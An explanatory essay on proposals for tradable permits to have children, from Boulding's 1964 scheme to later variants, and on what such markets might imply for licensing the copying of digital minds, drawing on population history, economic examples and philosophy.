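# Tradable permits to have children, and what they imply for licences to copy digital minds

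## What is a market in permits to have children, and how does the idea reach digital minds?

A market in permits to have children is a proposed way of limiting births. A government sets a cap on births and hands out permits for that number. A procreation permit is a legal entitlement to have one child, or a fraction of that entitlement, and its holder may use it, sell it or give it away. Someone who wants three children can buy permits from someone who wants one or none. The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed the scheme in 1964. Later economists amended and modelled it, and philosophers have attacked and defended it, but no state has ever run one.

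A similar question arises for minds that run on computers. If people could copy such a mind as easily as they copy a file, the number of minds could grow far faster than any human population has. A society that wanted to limit the number could forbid copying beyond some point, tax it, or issue licences and let people trade them. Boulding's generation had the same options for limiting births, and some of the arguments about them may also apply to copying minds.

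### What a birth costs other people

The economic case for limiting births starts from external costs, which fall on people other than the person who decides to incur them. Parents bear much of the cost of a child themselves. Cain (1971), in *Issues in the Economics of a Population Policy for the United States*, estimated this cost for an American family of the time. Food, housing, medical care and other expenses came to about $13,300 up to the age of eighteen. The mother lost about $11,500 in earnings, and the extra housework took time worth another $6,100. The total was roughly $31,000, as a present value at birth. Parents decide with something like this figure in mind, but they have much less reason to weigh what the child will cost everybody else, such as through more crowded roads or a school place that taxpayers fund.

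Suppose each birth costs other people a total of $5,000, an invented figure. One couple would pay at most $33,000 to have a child, and another would pay at most $40,000. Both go ahead, because each would pay more than the $31,000 a child will cost them. But the full cost, including the $5,000 to other people, is $36,000. By this measure, only the second couple's child is worth the cost, so a well-made policy would deter the first couple and leave the second alone.

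The problem is the $5,000 figure. Cain defined the congestion cost of extra people as the compensation everyone else would need to be as well off as before they arrived, and he thought this cost was real but small for the United States. He was scathing about larger claims. Pollution, he argued, comes from particular fuels, phosphates and insecticides, each with its own remedy, and reducing the population is a clumsy way to deal with any of them. This is a serious objection to any limit on births, because harm that a tax on smoke could fix does not count in favour of the limit.

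It is even debatable whether the figure is positive or negative. *Public goods and procreation* (Anomaly, 2014) points out that each new child affects many other people and that some children grow up to produce benefits nobody pays them for. Cain had already considered a version of this argument, that a larger population contains more geniuses. He replied that it would also contain more villains, and that anyone who wants more research should pay for research.

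The sum also leaves out the child. *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006), the fullest economic treatment of the scheme, notes that the idea of an optimal population becomes unclear once someone asks for whom it is optimal, because the policy itself determines who will exist. The paper sets this problem aside and assumes that a government has some sensible target. That is a fair way to study a market in permits, but trading can only help a society reach a target, not choose one.

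### Three remedies

Governments usually deal with an external cost in one of three ways. The bluntest is a ban or a fixed quota. With a quota on births, each person may have up to a set number of children and cannot transfer any unused allowance to someone else. China's one-child policy is the famous example.

With a tax, the government charges parents for the cost that falls on others, $5,000 in the example above, and lets them decide whether to have a child. It sets the charge but finds out only afterwards how many births result.

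Under a cap with tradable permits, the government fixes the total number of children and the market sets the price of a permit. Couples who want a child badly enough will buy permits from couples who care less. According to de la Croix and Gosseries, all proposals of this kind agree on a cap, allocate the rights and then allow trade, so that those who can cut back most cheaply make most of the cuts. Governments have used such schemes for air pollution, fish catches and, in the European Union, milk. Economists have also suggested them for inflation, asylum and government deficits, but no government had adopted those suggestions when de la Croix and Gosseries wrote.

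### The population scare of the 1960s

Boulding made the proposal in *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century*, where he listed population alongside war and entropy as traps that might permanently halt humanity's progress. He was writing around the time world population growth peaked, in 1963, at more than 2% a year (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*), though nobody could know then that it was the peak.

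By the end of the decade, the worry had become a popular cause. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted worldwide famines. *U.S. Population Growth and Family Planning* (Elliott, Landman and colleagues, 1970), a review prepared for the American family-planning organisation Planned Parenthood, shows the mood. The world was adding about 70 million people a year, or another New York City every six weeks. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz calculated that at the growth rates of the time there could be 18 billion people by 2050.

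Specialists disagreed largely about whether people wanted too many children or merely had more than they wanted. The demographer Frank Notestein was optimistic that better contraception would bring population growth down to manageable levels. The sociologist Kingsley Davis answered that contraception could prevent only the unwanted births, and that the wanted ones would still be too many. A 1960 survey seemed to support Davis. Married American women preferred 3.2 children on average, which was above replacement fertility, the roughly 2.1 children per woman at which a generation just replaces itself. A later analysis by Larry Bumpass and Charles Westoff, which Cain relied on, put the number actually wanted nearer 2.5 and found that about a fifth of births were unwanted. The difference matters for permits because a cap has little effect if people already want about as many children as it allows.

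Those who sided with Davis had to propose measures beyond contraception, and some of these were alarming. They included sterilising agents in the water supply, compulsory sterilisation of men with three or more children, and compulsory abortion for unmarried women. Economists' interest in a gentler limit is easiest to understand alongside these proposals. Boulding presented his licences as the scheme that needed the least social control and left the most room for individual choice.

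In 1969 Bernard Berelson of the Population Council, a research body in New York, reviewed 29 proposals for going beyond family planning. As Elliott and colleagues report, he classed Boulding's "child licenses" as involuntary fertility control, alongside putting sterilants in the water. He put a tax on births in a different group, with changes to welfare benefits. A tax and a permit could cost a couple the same amount, but having a child without a permit would break the law, and somebody would have to decide what happened next, whereas a couple who had a taxed child would only owe the state money. A memorandum sent to Berelson the same year placed permits among the measures whose effect would depend on a family's social and economic position. Two of the standing complaints about the scheme, that it is compulsion under another name and that it would press unequally on rich and poor, were therefore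 already apparent within five years of the proposal.

In much of the world, the fear of overpopulation has since given way to a fear of population decline. The global fertility rate has more than halved since the 1960s, according to Our World in Data, and United Nations figures show that 64 countries and territories had passed their peak population by 2026. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports new work by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who estimate that global fertility is below replacement and expect the world's population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the United Nations does. Few governments today would want to cap births, and some would like to increase them. De la Croix and Gosseries designed a version of the market that rewards births instead of charging for them.

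### Digital minds and copies

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and may have interests of its own. It could be an emulation, which reproduces the workings of a particular human brain in software, or an artificial intelligence that is not modelled on any particular brain. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Many artificial intelligences exist, but people disagree about whether any of them are digital minds.

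Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, identifies digital minds by outward signs: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in an environment, the capacity to learn, and general intelligence. A system needs several of these but not all. Shiller calls digital minds largely hypothetical for now, but he thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. His estimates are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so they are best taken as a reason to think about large numbers, not as a precise forecast.

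Digital minds differ from human beings in how new ones are made. Everything that makes a digital mind the mind it is, including whatever it has learned, is stored as data. An operator can copy the mind by loading that data onto a second machine and running it. The original keeps running undisturbed, and the copy starts from the same stored state with all the original's abilities. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, contrast this with human reproduction, which takes nine months and produces a baby with very few abilities. The copy needs only a machine and electricity, and more machines will be built for as long as the minds running on them earn enough to pay for them.

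By comparison, more than half of Cain's $31,000 was the mother's time, and the demands on mothers' time limit the number of children in every human society, whatever the law. Copying a digital mind takes no comparable time. The private cost of another copy is the price of running a computer, which has fallen for decades. An external cost that is tolerable when people reproduce slowly and at great expense could become intolerable when they can copy themselves in minutes for the price of electricity.

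Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that digital minds may need different rules on reproduction from biological minds that are otherwise their equals, because digital minds are so much easier to copy. Their reasons include the strain that mass copying would put on elections and welfare payments.

Digital minds are harder to count than babies. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats each running instance as a separate subject, but allows that instances sharing information might form a larger whole. Shiller considers whether one AI model on one cluster of chips, talking to a hundred people as a different virtual friend to each, would be one mind or a hundred. He counts each friend separately, which makes a hundred. A licensing office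 would have to choose how to count before issuing any licences, and a cap of a million would mean very different things depending on its choice.

### Whether digital minds have interests

This matters most if digital minds are moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. AI developers openly disagree about whether digital minds qualify. Suleyman (2026), the head of Microsoft's AI work, flatly denies in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that AIs feel, suffer or have preferences of their own. He thinks training them to believe otherwise is dangerous, because a system that thinks it has rights will be harder to control. He mainly criticises the AI company Anthropic, whose published constitution for its model Claude contains the sentence "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient".

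Many philosophers tie moral status to consciousness, though others do not require it. Bostrom and Shulman say only that it is not obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to any degree. *Artificial Persons* (2026) surveys a range of views that drop the requirement, including one on which sufficiently complex preferences and goals could give a system moral standing even without consciousness. Shiller thinks today's systems are moral patients only if most mainstream theories are wrong, or if the systems meet the theories' conditions in some way that is hard to see.

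None of this is close to settled, so we can only ask what would follow for a limit on copying digital minds if they do have interests. If Suleyman is right that they don't, a cap might still be sensible, because the copies could still harm humans. But nobody would owe the copies anything, and a large part of the moral argument would no longer apply.

### Three tests, and the evidence there is

Berelson asked six questions about every population policy he reviewed, including whether anyone could administer it, whether it was ethically acceptable and whether it would work. Three similar tests suit both permits to have children and licences to copy digital minds.

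- Efficiency: does the scheme keep to the cap at the lowest cost, so that the births or copies that go ahead are the ones people value most?
- Fairness: who gains and who loses, in money and in freedom, and how does the scheme treat the child or the copy, who had no say in it?
- Enforceability: can an authority find out about a birth or a copy that nobody licensed, and is there anything decent it can do about one that already exists?

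There is little evidence for answering these questions. De la Croix and Gosseries observed in 2006 that tradable procreation permits had never been put in place, and no state has introduced them since. The available evidence comes from theory, simulation, and markets in other kinds of permit. The theory is respectable enough that a version of de la Croix and Gosseries's model appeared in the *International Economic Review* in 2009. The other markets offer some encouragement. The American market in emission rights, created in 1990, became reasonably efficient within four years, according to a study that de la Croix and Gosseries cite. But that market dealt in industrial pollution, which has no interests of its own and which nobody longs for in the way people long for children.

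Even less has been written about permits for copies than about permits for births. Several writers have called for rules on the reproduction of digital minds, but nobody seems to have worked out a market in licences to copy them. Anyone arguing for or against such a market has to extend the arguments about births, and these could fail wherever a copy differs from a child.

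## What did Boulding propose, and how did later writers change it?

Boulding described his whole scheme in two paragraphs, which de la Croix and Gosseries reprint. He called it his only positive suggestion and admitted that people were merely amused when he proposed it, but insisted that he was serious. He left much of the design open, and later writers made very different choices about it.

### The scheme of 1964

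Each girl approaching maturity would receive a certificate entitling her to "say, 2.2 children". Boulding wanted whatever number would give a reproductive rate of one, so that each generation of women would be replaced by an equal number of daughters. The number has to be a little above two because parents have slightly more boys than girls, and because some girls die before they can have children.

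Boulding divided the certificate into tenths of a child, called deci-children, because nobody can have a fraction of a child. A girl would start with 22 units, and a woman would need ten to have one legal child. She could buy units, inherit them or receive them as a gift.

A woman who wants three children therefore needs 30 units and must buy 8, while a woman who wants one child uses 10 and can sell 12. Trade cannot raise the total, because every unit somebody buys is one somebody else has given up. Suppose three women have three children each and two women have one each. The first three need 24 extra units, and the other two have 24 to spare. The five women have 11 children, an average of 2.2. The average can fall below 2.2 if people leave units unused, but it cannot rise above 2.2 while everyone obeys the law.

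The small unit also makes the cap easy to adjust. A government that took one unit off each new certificate would lower the cap by about 4.5%. If it issued only whole permits, its smallest step would be from two children to one.

Boulding expected "the rich and the philoprogenitive" (people fond of having children) to buy units from the poor, from nuns and from maiden aunts. He also thought the trade would gradually make incomes more equal, a claim that economists later modelled.

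Boulding was undecided about whether to include men. The scheme could leave them out, because only women's fertility matters for the total. But a society might prefer to include them, and then every boy and girl would receive 11 or 12 units, and a woman could add to hers through marriage. A couple with 11 units each would still have 22 between them, but an unmarried woman could have only one child, rather than the two allowed under the first version, unless she acquired more units. A single man would have 11 units to sell.

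The price of a unit would depend on how many children people wanted. Suppose 1,000 women hold 22,000 units and want 2,500 children between them, the same average that Bumpass and Westoff estimated for American wives in the 1960s. They need 25,000 units, so the price rises until they have given up 300 of those births. If they want only 1,900 children, they need 19,000 units, so 3,000 are left over and the price falls to zero. Boulding thought a price of zero might be ideal, since births would stay under the cap, as he wanted, and people who wanted children could have them at no extra cost.

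If the price became very high, Boulding would have added grants for the "deserving but impecunious" and used taxes to restrain the less deserving. This is the weakest part of the proposal. Somebody would have to judge which would-be parents deserved help, and he had recommended the market because it needed so little control of that kind. Since the number of permits is fixed, grants would also only help some buyers outbid others, raising the price for everybody without a grant.

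### Why a cap on births does not fix the population

The demographer David Heer examined the scheme in 1975. De la Croix and Gosseries quote his main criticism, that Boulding's certificates would keep fertility close to replacement but would not stop the population from growing. Population size also depends on deaths and migration.

Deaths matter because a population that has been growing quickly has many more young people than old ones. An island might have 1 million old people, 2 million adults of working age and 4 million children when it adopts Boulding's scheme, after which each woman has just enough children to replace herself. A generation later, the 1 million old people have died, the 2 million adults have grown old, and the 4 million children have grown up and had 4 million children of their own. The population has risen from 7 million to 10 million. After another generation it reaches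 12 million and stops growing.

Births in the real world follow a similar pattern. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) puts them at around 132 million a year, the same as in the early 1980s, because the average woman now has far fewer children but there are more women to have them. In the countries furthest from replacement fertility, the number of women of childbearing age is likely to rise by 86% by 2054.

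Migration can matter just as much. The United Nations expects immigration to keep births increasing in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, although fertility in all four is low. Boulding would give certificates to girls who grow up in the country, but he did not say whether a woman who arrives at 25 should get one.

Heer's remedy was to let the government buy permits in the market. To prevent 1,000 births, it would buy 10,000 units and not use them. It could do the same to make up for births without a permit. The power to buy is useful because procreation permits last for life, whereas most pollution permits cover a fixed period. A woman who receives hers at 18 may not use them until she is 38, and a government that changed its mind in the meantime could hardly cancel them. De la Croix and Gosseries point out that a government able to buy permits at any time would have less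 need to alter the allotment for each new group of girls. But taxpayers have to pay for the permits, and every purchase raises the price for people who want children.

Another design ties births directly to deaths. Abegão (2020), in *An Old Solution to a Growing Problem?*, describes a proposal Fung made in China in 1998, during the one-child policy. Each death would release some birth quota, in the form of coupons, to the dead person's family, who could use or sell them. The coupons would expire after about 12 months, which is long enough to plan a pregnancy but too short to hoard them. This deals with the part of Heer's problem that comes from deaths, though a severe influenza winter would lead to a surge in licensed births the following year.

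It also gives families a reason to want a relative dead. Fung suggested that hopelessly ill people might choose an earlier, physician-assisted death so that their families could have a child, which he considered altruistic. He conceded that relatives might pressure the sick, or even healthy old people. Letting the family sell the coupons would hardly help, because even relatives who wanted no children would then gain money from the death.

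### When women have their children

Heer also wanted to influence the age at which women have children. If everyone lives to 75 and women have their children at 25, three generations are alive at any one time. Having the same number of children at 30 instead reduces this to two and a half generations, which makes the population a sixth smaller.

Heer proposed two ways of encouraging later births. Until the age of 35, people could lend their permits to the government and earn interest, so a woman who wanted children eventually would have a reason to wait and would get her permits back. The government would also issue permits only at 18, and nobody younger could buy them or receive them as a gift.

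The obvious weakness of the loans is that they pay women to put off having children until an age at which some will find it hard to conceive, and a permit is no use to a woman who can no longer become pregnant. The loans have also become less necessary, because women have started having children later without being paid interest to wait. In 1994, according to the United Nations, the average age of childbearing was below 30 in every country with fertility under 2.1. By 2024 it was above 30 in two thirds of such countries.

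### Children who die

In Boulding's scheme, a mother uses ten units for each birth. Boulding did not say what should happen if the child dies. Heer and the economist Herman Daly thought this unfair, especially to poor families, who lose children more often. Heer proposed giving the mother enough new units for another child if her child died before turning 18, and none if the child died later.

Daly preferred to make permits part of a person's estate. Each girl would receive her certificate at birth, and if she died before having a child, her parents or another heir could use or sell it. De la Croix and Gosseries note that boys would need certificates too if the scheme was to help parents who lost a son. With Boulding's numbers, parents would inherit 22 units from a daughter and none from a son if only women received certificates. If both sexes received 11 units, parents would inherit 11 from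 either, which is close to the ten Heer would have given them.

Both remedies would require a slightly lower initial allotment, because Boulding's 2.2 already allows for girls who die young. If their permits pass to someone else, or if the government replaces the units a bereaved mother has used, the same deaths are counted twice and the population grows. The error is small where few children die, but it would be serious in a country with high child mortality.

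### Daly's wider plan

Daly (1974) adopted Boulding's licences as one part of a larger design. *The Economics of the Steady State* described an economy in which the population and the stock of physical goods stay constant, and which uses as few raw materials and produces as little waste as possible. Daly thought it would need three institutions: birth licences to hold the population steady, government auctions of quotas for extracting basic resources, and a minimum income, with a maximum for both income and wealth, to limit inequality.

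Each part was meant to support the others. Governments could no longer promise the poor that growth would eventually make them richer, so they would have to redistribute. The money from the resource auctions could help pay for the minimum income. Daly also thought it more urgent that people enter the market on reasonably equal terms if it was to decide more of the important things in life, including who had children. A government could also tighten all three limits gradually.

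The resource quotas partly address Cain's complaint that limiting births is a clumsy way to fight pollution, because they restrict the damaging activity directly. But they also make the birth licences less necessary. Once a quota fixes how much oil or copper a country can extract, an extra child cannot increase the total and only means that more people must share it. In Daly's plan, then, a cap on births mainly protects the amount available to each person. That may still be worth protecting, but it is a weaker reason for such an intrusive law than preventing environmental damage. Daly called the plan speculative and warned that it might contain "terrible mistakes".

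He also declined to name an ideal population. He thought learning how to hold a population steady at about its present level was more important than knowing which level was best.

### Couples, individuals and a world market

In *Steady state economy at optimal population size* (2018), Lianos, an economist in Athens, thought Daly was avoiding the question. He argued that the world could support about three billion people comfortably without using resources faster than nature replaces them. The population was then more than seven and a half billion. He devised his own market in births to reduce it, and learned of Boulding's and Daly's versions only after a reviewer's comment led him to the earlier literature.

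Lianos would give every couple three shares, each worth half a child. A couple who want two children must buy one share, and a couple who want three must buy three. Couples could trade shares through an international exchange, so a Canadian couple might buy from a couple in China. If every couple wanted two children, he wrote, nobody would trade, and in practice the scheme would become a one-child policy. But that is true only if no couple would sell at any price. In a real market the price would probably rise until some couples settled for one child and sold their spare share.

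An average of 1.5 children is about 71% of the replacement level of 2.1. At that rate, births would halve in two generations. The total population would fall more slowly because the larger, older generations would still be alive, so Lianos's estimate that it would halve in about a century is plausible. His target of three billion is harder to defend because it depends on estimates of how much land and other resources each person needs, and he assumed that technology would not reduce those needs enough to matter. Daly's approach seems more sensible here, since a government can change the number of permits as it learns more.

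Giving shares to couples causes another difficulty. Abegão asks what would happen if two people had used or sold their shares before they became a couple. If they received three new ones, people could gain shares by changing partners. Lianos mentions that the right could belong to individuals instead, which would solve the problem and also allow single people to have children.

Earlier schemes mostly gave permits to women. The economist James Tobin discussed one such scheme briefly in 1970, without mentioning Boulding. Heer thought a women-only scheme might help to compensate women for discrimination, but he also considered giving permits only to men, in the hope of reducing births outside marriage. De la Croix and Gosseries could not quite see why that would work. They add that none of these writers considered what should happen to jointly held permits after a divorce.

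In *Less People*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed giving each person one "birthright", so that a couple could have two children without buying any more. Anyone could sell a birthright, but the sale would be final. Twins would use up both of a couple's birthrights, and a couple expecting triplets would have to buy a third before the birth, which could leave them desperate if no one wanted to sell. Suppes also suggested that people who wanted to buy a birthright for a third child might have to pass an examination like the one for adoptive parents.

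The three allotments have quite different effects on a family of the same size:

| Number of children | Boulding: a woman with 22 units | Lianos: a couple with 3 shares | Suppes: a couple with 2 birthrights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | sells 22 | sells 3 | sells 2 |
| 1 | sells 12 | sells 1 | sells 1 |
| 2 | sells 2 | buys 1 | no trade |
| 3 | buys 8 | buys 3 | buys 1 |
| 4 | buys 18 | buys 5 | buys 2 |

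Suppes imagined that by 2200 the world might have only a quarter of its 2008 population. His allotment of two children per couple would not achieve this alone. It is about 5% below replacement, so over the roughly seven generations until 2200 it would reduce the population by less than a third. Most of the reduction would have to come from people never using their birthrights and from governments buying birthrights up, as he suggested for countries as crowded as India.

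Suppes disagreed with Lianos about how far the market should extend. He thought it would be a mistake to impose a single world market for now, and wanted each large country, or group of small ones, to run its own. The American urban designer Michael Arth has promoted a simpler version, called birth credits, since the 1990s. In *Individual tradable birth licences*, a blog post mocking the whole idea, Rose (2015) explains that a woman could have as many children as she liked if she bought a licence for each extra one.

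### What a permit would cost today

When Boulding wrote, women had about five children each on average, so permits for 2.2 children each would have been scarce in most of the world. By 2024 the world average was 2.2, according to the United Nations. Fertility was below 2.1 in 55% of countries and territories, which together have more than two thirds of the world's people and include India, China, the United States, Brazil and Russia. In China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine, fertility was below 1.0.

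In all these countries, Boulding's permits would be worth nothing. Singapore's fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025, as Aris reports. At that rate, 1,000 women would use 8,700 of their 22,000 units and have 13,300 left over. A woman who wanted five children could get the extra units for free. Hoarding units in the hope that large families would become common again would be a poor investment, because the United Nations thinks it very unlikely that countries with very low fertility will return to a rate of 2.1 within 30 years.

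The price would be very different in Nigeria, the largest of the countries where women still have four or more children on average. For their 4,000 or more births, 1,000 women would need at least 40,000 units but would have only 22,000, so they would have to give up at least 1,800 births. Nobody knows how high the price would have to rise before they did.

A single world market would largely remove this difference. The average woman in the world now has almost as many children as Boulding's certificate allows, so Nigerians could buy the units that people in China and Singapore did not need, and the price would be close to zero everywhere. The scheme would then do very little to reduce births in Nigeria or anywhere else, and even less as fertility continued to fall. The United Nations expects the world average to reach 2.1 in 2050 and 1.8 by 2100, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think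 it has already fallen below replacement.

A tighter cap would make permits scarce again. Under Lianos's limit of 1.5 children per couple, a world averaging 2.2 would need to have nearly a third fewer births. But Singapore wants more births, and has committed close to S$7 billion in its 2026 financial year to encouraging marriage and parenthood. Permits to have children would not help it, because their price cannot fall below zero. To encourage births through a market, it would need the reverse scheme that de la Croix and Gosseries designed, in which people with few children have to pay people with more.

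## What does trading add to a fixed quota?

Suppose four couples live under a limit of eight births. A fixed quota allows each couple two children. With tradable permits, each couple starts with two and can buy or sell them. Couple A would pay up to $60,000 for a permit to have a third child, on top of what the child would cost them, and couple B would pay up to $35,000. Couple C would give up having a second child for $20,000 or more, and couple D for $10,000 or more. At a price of $25,000, A and B each buy a permit, and C and D each sell one.

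| Couple | Children under the quota | Children with trading | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | pays $25,000 | $35,000 |
| B | 2 | 3 | pays $25,000 | $10,000 |
| C | 2 | 1 | receives $25,000 | $5,000 |
| D | 2 | 1 | receives $25,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | | $65,000 |

Any price between $20,000 and $35,000 leads to the same two sales and the same total gain, though the price affects how the couples share that gain. C would not sell for less than $20,000, and B would not pay more than $35,000. To arrange the same result without a market, an official would have to find out how much each couple wanted a child, and every couple would have a reason to exaggerate.

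Trading can also increase the number of births. Suppose a fifth couple, E, receives two permits like the others but wants only one child. Without trading, E's second permit goes unused and the five couples have nine children. If E can sell the spare permit, somebody will buy it, and the five couples will have ten. A government that made an existing quota tradable would have to issue fewer permits to keep the number of births the same.

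Suppose that, of the four couples, A wants a third child just as much as before but can pay only $15,000. B outbids A for D's permit, at a price between $15,000 and $20,000, and A cannot afford C's. Only one permit changes hands, and the measured gain falls to $25,000. An economist would still call this efficient, because no further sale would suit both buyer and seller. But a bid depends on both how much people want something and how much money they have, and nobody can tell the two apart from the bid alone.

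This makes the starting allotment more important for births than for pollution. Schmalensee and Stavins (2015), in *Lessons Learned from Three Decades of Experience with Cap-and-Trade*, cite a standard result that pollution permits end up in the same hands after trading, whoever receives them first, unless trading is costly. A power station that receives an extra permit will sell it if the price exceeds the cost of cutting its emissions. Couple A could not afford to buy a third permit, but if the government had given them one, they might have refused $50,000 for it and had the child, because people do not need money to turn down an offer. So there may be several efficient outcomes, with different children in each, and the government partly chooses among them when it hands out the permits.

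The case for trading also depends on four assumptions: the cap is justified, buyers and sellers know what they are doing, trading is cheap, and nobody has a child without a permit.

### When the cap is wrong

Without any limit, the four couples would have ten children. If each birth costs other people $5,000, preventing two of them saves everyone else $10,000. The fixed quota denies A and B children worth a combined $95,000 to them, a net loss of $85,000. With trading, C and D give up children together worth $30,000 to them, and the net loss is $20,000. Trading makes a bad limit much less harmful, but the couples would still be better off with no limit. A cap of eight is right only if each birth costs other people between $20,000 and $35,000. The permit price also settles in that range.

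Trading therefore produces a price that officials can use to check the cap, which a fixed quota does not. If permits sell for $25,000 and officials think a birth costs other people only $5,000, the cap is too tight.

The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that the cost is positive. In Cato Unbound's *Population, Fertility, and Liberty*, he argues that people on balance benefit one another. More people have more ideas, and once somebody has a good one, billions of others can cheaply use it. A larger population also makes ideas more worth developing. An invention worth $1 to each user would not repay ten years' work on an island of a hundred people, but it would in a world of seven billion. Cain replied to such arguments that a society wanting more research should pay for it. That answers the point about inventors but not the one about the number of customers, which a research grant cannot increase.

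Caplan also points out that city dwellers pay high rents to live near millions of strangers, because crowds bring a wider choice of jobs, shops and company. Some large public expenses, such as defence and interest on the national debt, stay the same however many people share them. Caplan estimates that the average American child will eventually pay about $83,000 more in taxes than the child's public services cost, in 2009 dollars. He originally gave $217,000, but corrected it when he realised that this was the effect of becoming a parent, which on average means having about 2.6 children.

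If each birth brought other people a net benefit of $83,000, the cap on the four couples would cost everyone else $166,000. Trading would still save the couples $65,000 compared with a fixed quota, but it would recover none of that $166,000. In that case the government should encourage births, and Caplan recommends tax credits for parents. Based on the response to baby bonuses in Quebec, he thinks a credit of about $9,000 would be enough to produce one more birth.

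But the $83,000 is an average, and it depends on American taxes and public spending. Anomaly points out that productive workers benefit other taxpayers this way because the state redistributes income, and that some people cost more than they contribute. The figure also leaves out damage to the climate. Caplan would deal with pollution through pollution taxes, as Cain would. That is a good answer where governments charge enough for pollution, but where they don't, an extra person adds to the harm. Caplan also admits that a sufficiently crowded world would be worse for everyone, though he sees no sign of one. His case is strongest on ideas, and strong enough that nobody should assume a birth is a net cost.

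### Daly and the limits of nature

Caplan took much of this from the economist Julian Simon, who called people "the ultimate resource". Simon argued that buyers want the service a material provides and seldom care about the material itself. Someone who buys a copper pot wants something to cook in, and if copper becomes expensive, other people will find a substitute. In 1980 Simon bet Ehrlich that the prices of five metals would fall over the next ten years, and he won.

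Daly, who wanted birth licences as part of a steady-state economy, thought there were firm limits to such substitution. More fishing boats are no use without fish, and a sawmill is no use without a forest. These examples do not fully answer Simon's argument, because people who run out of wild fish can farm them. But farmed fish can keep the price low even after a wild stock has collapsed. Falling prices therefore show that buyers can get what they want, but something of value may still have been lost.

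Critics on the left have also objected to Daly's plan for strict limits with trading inside them. They argue that firms, which must make profits to survive, have a strong incentive to lobby for a loose limit, and that if they succeed, the trading makes little difference to the environment. The early history of the European carbon market supports this criticism. A cap on births would instead face pressure from would-be parents and their families, whom an elected government might find harder to resist than a steel company.

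### Whose gain counts?

The $65,000 in the example belongs entirely to the four couples and includes nothing for the children. With trading, A and B each have a third child, and C and D each forgo a second. It is hard to know what to include for these children, because the two who are born would not otherwise have existed, and the two who are not born never exist to have a complaint.

One form of this difficulty is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a government sets a loose cap and the country becomes crowded a century later. Someone born there may have a worse life than people would have had in a less crowded country. But a tighter cap would have changed who had children and when, so that person would probably never have been born. It is therefore hard to say that the loose cap made them worse off. Anomaly describes two responses.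 Some philosophers judge policies by how well people's lives go, whoever those people are. Joel Feinberg argued instead that future people can have rights that today's actions will violate once those people exist.

Caplan takes the simpler view that most people are glad to be alive, so existence benefits the child. If that benefit counts, any cap seems to do great harm, because each birth it prevents deprives somebody of an entire life. The same cap may seem to do little harm if only people who will exist anyway count. Market theory can't settle who should count.

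The puzzle matters far more for choosing a cap than for choosing between tradable permits and a fixed quota. In the example, eight children are born with or without trading. If their lives would be about equally good in both cases, the $65,000 is a real gain on almost any view. Someone who thinks existence is a great benefit should object to the limit of eight, whether or not the couples can trade.

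### A limit on pollution may encourage births

Cain advised tackling pollution directly and leaving births alone. But *The natalist bias of pollution control* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2011) presents a mathematical model in which capping pollution and letting people trade the permits leads to more births. Adults in the model divide their time between work, leisure and raising children, and only work causes pollution. The permits make polluting expensive, which has the same effect as a tax on earnings. Parents then lose less income for each hour they spend with their children, so they choose to have more children.

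For a population of a given size, the cap multiplies the number of children each person has by

1 + pq / ((1 − ap)k)

Here *p* is the price of a pollution permit, *q* is the household's free allotment of permits, *a* is the pollution caused by each unit of output, and *k* is what a person could produce by working all the time. If *p* is zero, the cap has no effect on births. A higher price increases the top of the fraction by making the free allotment worth more, and reduces the bottom by lowering what people keep from their work. Both changes lead to more children. Parents also spend less on educating each child.

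De la Croix and Gosseries then simulated the world economy in steps of 25 years. In one version, a cap takes effect in 2033 and holds world output at $100 trillion a year. The cap works like a 24% tax on production and raises fertility in that period from about 2.1 children per woman to 2.3. In another, technology becomes 1% cleaner each year, so the government can let output rise without more pollution.

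| | No cap | Constant cap | Constant cap with cleaner technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population in 2058 | 8.1 billion | 8.9 billion | 8.9 billion |
| Population in 2208 | 8.5 billion | 12.2 billion | 8.5 billion |
| Income per person in 2083 | $27,300 | $9,600 | $17,100 |
| Income per person in 2208 | $38,200 | $8,200 | $37,500 |

Extra births cause only roughly an eighth of the fall in income under the constant cap. If the 8.5 billion people expected in 2208 without a cap had to share $100 trillion, they would have about $11,800 each. An additional 3.7 billion people reduce this to $8,200. The rest of the fall comes from limiting output for almost two centuries while assuming that technology never becomes cleaner.

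De la Croix and Gosseries chose the level of the cap only as an illustration. They also assumed that children consume nothing, that environmental policy does not speed up the invention of cleaner technology, and that pollution does not make workers ill. They accept that treating health more realistically would weaken the effect but doubt that it would reverse it. The direction of the effect is plausible, since Cain reported evidence from American cities in 1940 and 1960 that higher wages for wives reduced births by more than higher family income increased them. The size of the effect is much less certain, especially where a carbon price takes far less than 24% of people's earnings.

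In the model, a pollution cap still leaves one problem unsolved. Parents who have a large family do not take into account that the next generation will have to divide the same cap among more people. One remedy is grandfathering, which means allocating permits according to how much each party polluted before the scheme began, so that a growing population would receive no extra permits. De la Croix and Gosseries doubt this would be enough, because the cap would still make work less rewarding. They suggest limiting population as well, perhaps with separate tradable permits, but they also mention women's education, which lowers birth rates without restricting anyone's freedom to have children. They did not test whether two caps would work better than one.

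### What other permit markets have achieved

The best evidence that trading saves money comes from the American market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 generating units at power stations. Their owners received free permits, based mainly on how much fuel the units had burned in 1985–87, and could use, sell or save them. Schmalensee and Stavins report that emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, although power stations generated 25% more electricity from coal.

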